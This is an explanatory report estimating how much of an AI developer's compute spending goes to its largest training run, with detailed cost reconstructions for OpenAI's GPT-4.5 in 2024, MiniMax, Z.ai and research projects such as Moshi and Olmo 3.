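# How much of an AI developer's compute budget goes to its largest training run

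## From a capital budget to one training run

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained AI model into a working one. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the computing alone can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. These companies now spend far more than that on computing as a whole. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The largest run accounts for only a fraction of such a bill, because developers also use the same chips to answer customers' requests, run experiments and train other models. They rarely disclose the fraction, so outsiders estimate it from company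 accounts, chip counts and rental prices.

### What a run is, and what else uses the chips

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pre-training, the chips process batches of text, the model predicts each next word or word fragment, and the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The chips exchange their results and repeat the step many thousands of times. In post-training, which follows, the model learns from examples of good answers and, increasingly, from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt (called a rollout), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

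A final training run produces the version of a model that a developer releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) includes both pre-training and post-training in the final run, and counts a base model only once when the developer also releases a fine-tuned version. A developer's largest training run is the final run it spends the most on in a given period, usually a year.

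Serving customers is the most visible other use. Running a trained model to produce outputs is inference, and every chatbot reply or piece of generated code requires some. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they use their chips, and their categories list separately the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. Inside the company, the chips have several more jobs:

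- Experiments test a new design, dataset or training recipe at small and medium scale. Some are rehearsals for the final run itself, or "derisking runs", which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates of final-run costs.
- Existing models write synthetic data, such as worked solutions or rephrased documents, on which later models train.
- Rollouts take up chips whenever a team does reinforcement learning. Those that train the released model belong to its final run. Those that test a method beforehand are experiments.
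- Smaller models need training too. If the developer releases them, each has a final run of its own, though not the largest one.
- Some models never come out, because they disappointed or because something better overtook them.
- Staff run evaluations and use the company's own models as coding agents.

Some chips also sit idle, as spares, during breakdowns, or in new racks that nobody has put to work yet.

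Experiments take so much compute because a failed large run is so expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who described experiments as essential before a long pre-training run because a developer wants to know that the algorithm is right before committing to the run.

R&D compute here means all compute except what is used to serve customers, so it includes final runs, experiments and internal inference. Other writers divide compute differently. Dean and Larsen, for instance, count rollouts as internal inference, along with coding agents, which makes it hard to isolate the cost of a run using their categories.

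### Purchase price, rent and the cost of a run

Capital spending, or capex, is money a company pays up front for lasting assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Compute spending is what a developer pays in a year to use AI chips, either as rent or, if it owns them, as depreciation and running costs. Often the capital spending is in a cloud provider's accounts and the compute spending is in the developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent it from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but each allocates only part of them to its AI laboratories.

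Compute is an operating expense for a developer that rents it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The prospectus also contains lease agreements with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Spread evenly, the leases come to about $25 billion a year, and the cost of a run should be compared with this yearly figure rather than the five-year total.

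There are two more ways to measure the cost of a single run. Cluster purchase cost is the full price of the chips and facilities the run uses. Amortised run cost is the share of that price attributed to the weeks or months the run occupies them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to acquire, and that the run's share of that cost, plus electricity, was about $40 million. Writers may call either figure "the cost of GPT-4", although the first is 20 times the second.

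An example with round numbers shows where such gaps come from. Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips for $40,000 each, including servers, networking and buildings, and expects them to last five years. It then trains one model on all of them for 100 days. Suppose also that renting a chip costs $2 per hour, which was close to the going rate in 2024 for an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time.

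| Quantity | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster purchase cost | 100,000 chips × $40,000 | $4 billion |
| Amortised run cost | $4 billion × 100 days ÷ 1,825 days | about $220 million |
| Rent for the run | 240 million chip-hours × $2 | $480 million |
| Rent for a full year | 876 million chip-hours × $2 | about $1.75 billion |

The run uses about an eighteenth of the cluster's life, so its share of the purchase price is $220 million, or 91 cents per chip-hour. Someone renting the chips pays $2 per chip-hour. The extra $1.09, or about $260 million over the run, covers what the purchase price leaves out.

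Electricity accounts for about $33 million of it, assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a fifth more power for cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the draw of an H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, at about 1.45 kilowatts. The cost of capital is larger, since a 10% yearly return on $4 billion comes to $110 million over 100 days. If the owner finds tenants for only 80% of the cluster's life, each rented chip-hour has to cover 23 cents more of the purchase price, which adds $55 million. On these invented but plausible assumptions, about $60 million remains for staff, repairs and profit.

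Writing off the cluster evenly over five years is debatable. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as newer chips offer more performance per dollar, which leaves it worth about 72% of its price after one year. On that schedule, the 100-day run would use up roughly $340 million of a new cluster's value but about $245 million if the cluster were a year old, so developers that insist on the newest chips bear the steepest depreciation. Across the models Cottier and colleagues studied, rental prices gave costs about twice as high, on average, as their own method based on hardware and energy. They expected public rental prices to overstate what large developers pay, since those developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

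The purchase price measures the cost of entering the business, while the amortised cost and the rent measure the cost of one more model. Mixing these measures in one calculation can misstate a run's share of the budget. Suppose a developer rents the example's 100,000 chips all year and uses them only for AI work. Its 100-day run uses 27% of the year's chip-hours and accounts for 27% of the year's rent. Dividing the run's $220 million amortised capital cost by the year's $1.75 billion rent would give 12.5%, and dividing the chips' purchase price by that rent would give 228%.

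### The annual share

The annual share is the cost of a run divided by the developer's compute spending for the year, with both at the same kind of price. It splits into three factors:

annual share = (R&D share of compute spending) × (final runs' share of R&D compute) × (largest run's share of final runs)

This is true by definition, since the top of each fraction cancels with the bottom of the next. It is useful because the evidence for the three factors comes from different sources and varies widely in quality.

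The R&D share is the easiest to find. Epoch AI estimates that R&D and inference each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Using press reports, it estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, which makes the R&D share 60%.

Final runs' share of R&D compute is harder to estimate, because an outsider has to estimate the cost of every model the company released. Denain and Wu did so for three developers and got figures between about 10% and 23%, the lowest being OpenAI's for 2024. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2, which would put the final run's share much higher, at about 45%. Their estimate covers the development of one particular model, whereas Denain and Wu divided by everything a company spent on R&D compute, including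 work that led to no released model. The company-wide figure is the right one for the annual share.

The third factor depends on how a developer divides compute among its models. It would be close to 100% if the developer trained one giant model and a few variants that use little compute, but much lower if it trained several models of similar size. If it were 50%, the figures above would give an annual share of 2.5% at the low end (50% × 10% × 50%) and about 7% at the high end (60% × 23% × 50%). Because the inputs come from different companies and years, this range is only a rough idea of the size, not an estimate for any particular developer.

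The figures so far are in dollars, but engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP). The number of FLOP a dollar buys depends on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. If the 100,000 chips in the example were H100s, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation. At 10%, they would perform less than a third as many for the same rent. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to achieve lower utilisation than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Final runs therefore probably have a larger share of a developer's FLOP than of its spending. If they took 10% of R&D spending at 35% utilisation while everything else ran at 20%, they would account for 16% of the FLOP. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, since it consists largely of inference, which uses the chips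 less efficiently.

### Annual share and peak chip share

The largest run can use a small share of a developer's annual compute and still occupy a large part of its chips while it is under way. The fraction of chips it occupies during that time is its peak chip share. If the fleet stays constant, the annual share is the peak chip share multiplied by the fraction of the year the run lasts, so a run that occupies 40% of the chips for three months uses 10% of the year's compute. Reports that a company has put "half its chips" on a new model are therefore compatible with an annual share well below half.

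However, fleets have grown. OpenAI's own figures for electrical power show that its fleet roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI converts such fleets into H100-equivalents, which count each chip in proportion to its rated speed. By that measure, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year.

With this kind of growth, a training run's share of the year's compute depends on when it starts. Suppose a developer's fleet triples smoothly over a year, and a three-month run uses 40% of the chips available on its first day, with no chips added later. The run would use about 5.5% of the year's compute if it started on 1 January, and about 12.5% if it started on 1 October. A developer that trains its largest model just after a large delivery of chips will therefore show a higher annual share than one that trains before the delivery, even if both give the run the same fraction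 of their available chips.

### Why the share matters

Forecasts of the largest future model usually start with total spending or chip counts, because companies announce those, and then multiply by the share that goes to one run. The estimated size of the run is proportional to that share. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If its largest run used 3% of that year's spending, it would cost $1.5 billion, and at 10% it would cost $5 billion. Forecasts based on capital budgets also require an estimated share, because a company with a $100 billion capital budget won't necessarily spend it all on one training cluster.

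Compute-based rules apply once a model's training passes a set number of FLOP. Denain and Wu note that people who discuss such thresholds often mean the final run alone, and on that reading a developer can multiply its R&D compute without getting closer to the threshold. Something like this may already have happened. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

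The share also affects how easily others can catch up. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from publications, rumours or the finished model can skip much of the search and pay mainly for the run.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish a breakdown of their chip use, perhaps every two weeks, and to have outside auditors check it. Denain and Wu have had to rely on what companies write for investors, and say their best source so far is stock-market filings.

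## OpenAI in 2024: $7 billion of compute and a $400 million run

Denain and Wu give a figure of 10% for OpenAI's final runs in 2024, compared with roughly 12% and 23% at two much smaller Chinese companies. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which estimated the cost of the final runs and compared it with press reports of the company's compute bill. OpenAI rented its chips from Microsoft that year, so the bill reflects rental prices.

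### The bill

The Information and The New York Times reported, from documents that OpenAI gave its investors in September 2024, $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was amortising over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years of accounts, so a $1 billion charge in 2024 can represent more than $1 billion of compute. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years and doubled the charge to $2 billion, which brings the total to $6.8 billion.

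Epoch AI combined OpenAI's spending on training and research into $5 billion of R&D compute, because it is unknown how OpenAI told the two apart. Final training runs took about $500 million of this. That is only about a sixth of the $3 billion that OpenAI labelled training, so most of that $3 billion must have paid for something other than the runs behind released models.

### Rebuilding the cost of GPT-4.5

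Most of the $500 million went to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI usually calculates the cost of a run from its estimated FLOP. For GPT-4.5 it had better evidence about the chips and the dates, so it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. The number of chips comes from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another analyst's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

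| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |

Epoch AI gives each input a 10% chance of being below its low value and a 10% chance of being above its high value. The middle column shows the geometric mean of the two, which suits ranges this wide because it is above the low value by the same factor as it is below the high one. Multiplying the middle values gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $392 million, or about $400 million.

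The three low values give a cost of $130 million and the three high ones give $1.19 billion, but all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If they vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a proportional scale), there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million. Cluster size accounts for half of that uncertainty, so a better count of the chips in Arizona would narrow the range more than a better price estimate would.

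The other models cost much less to train, though Epoch AI knows less about each of them. It estimates that GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024, took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, took a tenth to a fifth of that. The reasoning models in the "o" series started from these two, and Epoch AI estimates that the added reinforcement learning took between 1% and 30% of the base models' compute. For Sora Turbo, which generates video, the high estimate is 100 times the low one.

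At 35% utilisation and $2.12 per chip-hour, the middle values of these ranges add up to about $67 million, including various updates to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 brings the total to $459 million. Epoch AI's own total is a little higher, probably because the average of a range as wide as Sora Turbo's is well above its middle.

### About 6% of the year's bill

Three factors determine the annual share. R&D took $5 billion of the $6.8 billion spent on compute, or 74%. Final runs took $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute, in the more precise version of the estimate that Denain and Wu use. GPT-4.5 took $392 million of the spending on final runs, or 82%.

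74% × 9.6% × 82% ≈ 5.8%

The largest run's estimated share of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending ranges from 3% to 11%, counting only the uncertainty in GPT-4.5's cost. The third factor is unusually high because OpenAI trained one very large model that year and several far smaller ones, so the largest run accounted for nearly all the compute spent on final runs.

Using the cluster's purchase price would greatly overstate the run's share of compute spending. At $40,000 per chip, as in the earlier example, 63,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion, or 37% of OpenAI's compute bill. But OpenAI paid only for about four months of use, after which the chips were free for other work.

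### Up to 40% of the chips

GPT-4.5's peak chip share was much higher than 6%. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's year-end figures for electrical power that it had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. The estimate assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time, with a lag of a few months between sale and installation. It then divides the power by what each kind of chip draws, including the chip's share of the server's power.

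If the fleet grew smoothly between those dates, OpenAI had about 159,000 H100-equivalents at the start of May and 277,000 at the end of September. A run on 63,000 H100s would have occupied 40% of the fleet when it began and 23% when it ended. The starting share would have been 25% at the low end of Epoch AI's range for the cluster's size and 63% at the high end. OpenAI may well have used close to a third of its computing power for a few months on a model that accounts for about 6% of its annual compute spending.

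These numbers don't quite fit together because they are based on different prices per chip-hour. A run that uses an average of about 30% of the chips for a third of a year accounts for 10% of the year's chip-hours. If the fleet grew smoothly, it supplied about 1.9 billion H100-equivalent hours in 2024, so a bill of $6.8 billion works out to $3.61 per hour. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is based on $2.12 per hour.

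One possible reason is that the bill includes storage, networking and ordinary servers. OpenAI was also still using older A100 chips, which do about a third of an H100's work on this measure and probably cost more per unit of computing. Or the fleet may have been larger than the estimate based on power capacity. Epoch AI's second model, which starts from OpenAI's spending, puts the fleet at 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If the fleet was larger in the same proportion all year, GPT-4.5 used about 7.5% of the chip-hours. Epoch AI trusts the power-based figure more, because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and the spending model needs more assumptions.

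At $3.61 per hour, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $670 million. That is probably too high, because the rate includes the extra cost of older chips, and GPT-4.5's H100s were newer than some of the rest of the fleet. But when the run and the total compute bill are priced the same way, 6% looks more like the low end of a central range that extends to 10%.

### How far the total could be off

The $6.8 billion has weaknesses of its own. The table keeps the cost of GPT-4.5 at $392 million and changes only the total.

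| Reading of the 2024 bill | Total | GPT-4.5's annual share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute of $1 billion | $5.8 billion | 6.8% |
| Epoch AI's reading | $6.8 billion | 5.8% |
| Inference of $2.4 billion | $7.4 billion | 5.3% |
| Research compute of $3 billion | $7.8 billion | 5.0% |
| Microsoft's own inference added (25%) | $8.5 billion | 4.6% |
| All R&D, cost of revenue, sales and marketing | $11.6 billion | 3.4% |

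The investor documents date from September, so their figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. OpenAI also used the documents to make its case to investors, and it was giving them much longer-term forecasts. Weinberg (2024), in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, reported that OpenAI expected no profit until 2029.

OpenAI's forecasts have been far more accurate over a few months than over several years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, the company predicted in early 2025 that it would burn $7 billion of cash that year, and it burned about $8 billion. Its forecast for 2026 rose from $8 billion to $25 billion within a year. It is therefore a minor problem that the 2024 figures include one projected quarter.

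OpenAI's audited accounts provide a firmer check. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports the main figures from leaked documents, which the Financial Times also verified. In 2024 OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development, and its cost of revenue, which should include most of the expense of serving customers, was $2.65 billion. The $5 billion of R&D compute fits within the research and development total and leaves $2.8 billion for researchers' pay, data and other costs.

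The accounts also put a lower limit of 3.4% on GPT-4.5's share of compute spending. That would be its share if all of OpenAI's spending on R&D, cost of revenue, and sales and marketing had gone on compute, which is impossible because OpenAI also had to pay staff. The total includes sales and marketing because OpenAI may have recorded some of the cost of serving free users there. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, suspect that it did so in 2025, since the marketing figures in the press are otherwise hard to reconcile.

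The $1.8 billion for inference looks somewhat low given later reporting. Sevilla and colleagues cite $2.4 billion for inference and hosting in 2024. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin that year was 40%, which on revenue of $3.7 billion would put the cost of running the models at $2.2 billion. Using either figure lowers the annual share only slightly.

Under a two-year amortisation schedule, OpenAI's 2024 accounts would also have included half of the previous year's research compute. The $1 billion charge would therefore match 2024 spending on research compute if that spending was flat. Spending would approach $2 billion only if OpenAI had spent very little the year before, and under a three-year schedule it could be as high as $3 billion. These differences change the annual share by no more than about a percentage point, but they have a larger effect on the final runs'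 share of R&D compute, which would be 12% with $1 billion of research compute and 8% with $3 billion.

The bill also leaves out chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot and the Azure cloud service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including them might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%. Leaving them out seems right, because OpenAI didn't pay for those chips and couldn't have moved them to a training run. The choice does affect comparisons with Anthropic, which pays for the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models and counts all the revenue as its own.

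### Which runs count

Epoch AI's choice of models affects the 9.6% more than the 6%. To allow for the delay between training and release, it matched spending in 2024 with models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Using calendar 2024 for both would have excluded GPT-4.5 and reduced final runs to little more than 1% of R&D compute. Epoch AI included the version of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI previewed in December 2024 but not the one released the following April, although some of the April version's training may have taken place in 2024.

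With only a handful of models a year, a ratio like this will vary a lot depending on when the largest one falls. GPT-4.5's share of annual compute is more reliable because it depends on when the run took place, and May to September is well within the year.

If OpenAI trained a large model in 2024 and then abandoned it, Epoch AI's method counts the whole run as research. Someone measuring the compute used in large runs of any kind would count it as a training run instead. One abandoned model at half the cost of GPT-4.5 would raise training runs from 9.6% of R&D compute to about 14%. Training runs would reach half of R&D compute only if OpenAI had abandoned five models the size of GPT-4.5, which together would have used about half of the fleet's chip-hours for the year. So even with a few expensive failures, most R&D compute would still have gone to other things.

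Denain and Wu doubt that models a company serves to customers but never releases publicly make much difference, since such models probably share a backbone with a public one and need little extra training.

### Spending since 2024

OpenAI's compute has grown so quickly that the 2024 figures now describe a much smaller company.

| Year | Compute spending | Power at year-end | H100-equivalents at year-end |
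|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (plan) | 5–6 GW (forecast) | – |

The estimate of chips at the end of 2025 is fairly reliable. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and its spending model, which disagreed with the power model about 2024, gives 1.64 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the $50 billion figure in court testimony during the company's legal battle with Elon Musk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) also reports that the company's computing costs were roughly $30 million in 2017. You's November 2026 estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year is consistent with the increase from $16.3 billion to $50 billion.

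R&D probably took between half and 60% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues put R&D compute at $8.3 billion and inference at about $8.8 billion, with 40% to 50% of the inference going to people who paid nothing. Epoch AI still uses this roughly even split. But the audited accounts that Zitron published later show $10.59 billion of payments to Microsoft under research and development alone, which he takes to be mostly the cost of training models. If all of that was for compute, the year's total was above $19 billion and R&D took at least 55% of it, before counting anything OpenAI rented for research from other providers. Some of the payment may have been for other services, which would lower R&D's share.

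Only projections are available for 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training, according to The Decoder's summary of internal documents that The Information obtained. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, projects $14.1 billion for inference. The total would be about $46 billion, close to Brockman's figure, and the R&D share would rise to about 69%, almost back to its 2024 level.

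Actual results may lean further towards serving customers than projected, since extra customers need extra inference and revenue may exceed the $30 billion that the same projections assumed for the year. Sacra reports revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports $10 billion in the third. That makes $22.4 billion in nine months, so even a flat fourth quarter would beat the plan. Demand also exceeded OpenAI's expectations in 2025, and The Decoder says the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice.

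In the longer projections, training remains about two-thirds of the total, at nearly $440 billion out of $665 billion through 2030. OpenAI has since raised its plans. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares the company's February target of about $600 billion by 2030 with the $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 in a July presentation. Stan cautions that the later number covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

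None of these documents separates final runs from the rest of training. If the 2024 pattern still held, OpenAI's $32 billion for training in 2026 would include about $3 billion for final runs, but this extrapolates from one year in which a single model dominated. No newer estimate of OpenAI's final-run share appears to exist. Epoch AI still referred to the 2024 work when it launched its explorer of chip users in September 2026, and its *Data Insights* had added no update by early December. A stock-market filing might give better figures, but The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has put off any listing until at least 2027.

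The largest run's share of OpenAI's annual compute budget has probably fallen since 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, and the budget more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. If no run in 2025 cost more than GPT-4.5's $392 million, the largest took at most 2.4% of that year's $16.3 billion budget. To return to 6% in 2026, OpenAI would need to spend about $3 billion on one run, more than seven times the cost of GPT-4.5's run.

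## Developers whose compute bills can be checked: MiniMax, Z.ai and open research projects

MiniMax and Z.ai are the two Chinese companies in Denain and Wu's comparison. Their final runs took an estimated 22.6% and 12.3% of R&D compute, against OpenAI's 9.6%. Both companies had to publish prospectuses before joining the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so their compute bills come from filed accounts, whereas OpenAI's came from press reports. Some research groups have gone further and published the chip-hours used at each stage of developing a model. In these records, the final run's share of compute ranges from less than 4% to two-thirds, and much of the variation comes from differences in what each group counted.

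### From the prospectuses to a share

MiniMax offers chatbots, voice models and a video generator called Hailuo. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM language models. As in the OpenAI estimate, Denain and Wu compared a year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Spending period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
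| Models released | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $32 million | $27 million |

The R&D figures are the more reliable half of the calculation. MiniMax's accounts separate training, fine-tuning and experiments, which it records as R&D expenses, from inference for customers, which it records under cost of sales. The company rents all the computing it uses for R&D. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its figure covers only the fees it paid to outside providers. Including that equipment would raise the bill and lower the final runs' share.

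The companies don't disclose what each final run cost. Denain and Wu started from the estimated FLOP of each model and converted them into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The term in brackets is the FLOP that a chip actually performs in an hour, so the division gives chip-hours. They assumed that both companies used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion FLOP per second, but slower memory and links between chips, so they assumed a fairly low utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training. They used a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the same range that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5.

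At the middle of both ranges (23% and $2.12), a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.2 million chip-hours and costs $2.6 million. The cost falls to $1.2 million at the most favourable ends of the ranges and rises to $5.6 million at the least favourable. For MiniMax-M2, Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed about 50% higher, because MiniMax trained it in a lower-precision number format that chips process faster.

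They then ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each draw used the same utilisation and price for all the models, because they reasoned that these depend more on the market and the period than on the particular model. This widens the final range, because a wrong price shifts every model's cost in the same direction, so the errors can't cancel. Price and pre-training utilisation alone produce a 90% range from about half to about twice the central estimate.

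Utilisation during reinforcement learning is less clear. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the Substack edition has the same mismatch. The geometric means of these ranges are 10% and 3.2%, so the same amount of reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of every model's FLOP, using the appendix's range instead of the main text's would raise the cost of final runs by 44% and Z.ai's share from 12.3% to 17.7%.

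For MiniMax without its video models, they report a middle estimate of 12.2% and a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, slightly narrower than a factor of two each way. The range would have been wider if reinforcement learning had been a large part of the cost and its utilisation could vary tenfold. This suggests that either they used the utilisation figures in the main text, or reinforcement learning was too small a part of the cost for the choice to matter much.

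### The Hailuo estimate

Hailuo 02, a video model, is the largest part of the MiniMax figure. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, though $18 million would be 56% of the $32 million in the table. They consider the estimate plausible mainly because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue that year, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. This is weak evidence for an estimate that makes up roughly half of the total.

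Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu point out that this figure is too low, because it removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves its experiments in the denominator. If Hailuo accounted for the same share of R&D compute as of revenue, the figure for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

### Which year the bills cover

The R&D totals may also be for the wrong year. MiniMax's prospectus puts cloud services for training at 460.8% of revenue in 2024, and Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* reports revenue of $30.5 million for that year. The product is $141 million, the same figure that Denain and Wu use for the twelve months to September 2025. But Epoch AI's own breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for just the first nine months of 2025. Adding a quarter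 of the 2024 total to cover the other three months gives about $177 million, which lowers the final runs' share from 22.6% to 18%.

Z.ai's total of $216 million also probably refers to calendar 2024, not the twelve months to June 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown shows $183 million of R&D compute in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the half-year before it, and a jump of that size is hard to believe. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that the company's R&D expenses grew by 44.9% in 2025, to 3.18 billion yuan. That puts the 2024 figure at about $305 million, which is enough to include $216 million of compute. If half of that compute spending fell in the second half of 2024, the bill for the twelve months to June 2025 is about $291 million and the final runs' share is 9%.

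These corrections lower the final runs' share of compute spending, so the main finding that final runs make up a minority of it still holds. They also show that estimates based on checkable bills can be off by about a quarter.

The annual share also includes compute for serving customers, which was a small item at both companies. Using Epoch AI's breakdown, R&D took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half. If Hailuo 02 was MiniMax's largest run and cost $18 million, its annual share was:

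79% × 18% × 56% ≈ 8%

Because Hailuo's cost is uncertain, MiniMax's largest run could have taken anywhere from 2% to 23% of its compute budget. Z.ai's largest run must have taken less than 12%, because all its final runs together took no more than 12%. OpenAI's 6% for GPT-4.5 is well within both ranges, even though OpenAI's compute bill was more than 20 times as large.

Both companies have increased their R&D spending since their prospectuses. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives R&D expenses of $296.9 million, up from $124.3 million a year earlier, and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Even after subtracting the pay of everyone at the company, $228 million is left for the six months, which is more than the twelve-month compute bill above. Z.ai's R&D spending rose 36.6% over the same period, to 2.1 billion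 yuan, Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters. Neither set of results separates final runs from other research, so the shares from the prospectuses remain the most recent.

### Research groups that counted chip-hours

The oldest useful records cover two early large language models, OPT-175B and BLOOM. OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. Its developers put the total cost at "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run, which Cottier and colleagues interpret as about twice the cost of that run. They also report that the final run of BLOOM, an openly developed multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used about 37% of the project's energy. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) put BLOOM's final run at 31% of the project's compute on the cluster where that run took place. Its share of the whole project's compute was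 therefore probably lower.

Their own study covers Moshi, a model from the French lab Kyutai that holds spoken conversations. Kyutai gave them logs of 3,534 training runs over nine months, along with totals for the language model Moshi is built on. The whole project took 372 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip running for a year). Training the final versions took less than 4% of this, while architecture design and tuning took 71%. Failed runs and debugging took almost 14%, and another 11% went to safety analyses and ablations, in which researchers change one component to measure its effect.

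Most of the experiments were tiny, but 13% of the logged runs used 89% of the compute. The 19 runs that took more than three GPU-years each together used 30%. The main model's final pre-training run took only about five GPU-years, so a number of Kyutai's experiments were close to full size. López-Rauhut and colleagues think Kyutai needed these large experiments because few people had trained speech models of this kind before, whereas developers of text models can test an idea on a small model and predict fairly well how it will work on a large one. Kyutai stopped most failed runs quickly, and although 42% of the runs failed, they used only 10% of the compute.

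The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has published the most detailed record for ordinary language models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 8.34 million GPU-hours for the institute's Olmo 3 family of models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Final runs took 17.8% of those GPU-hours.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | All ÷ final |
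|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| Training on preferred answers | 67,000 | 1,900 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 12 |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 5.6 |

Mid-training is a shorter stage of training on carefully chosen data. It has the most extreme ratio because the institute tried many data recipes and the final stage was brief.

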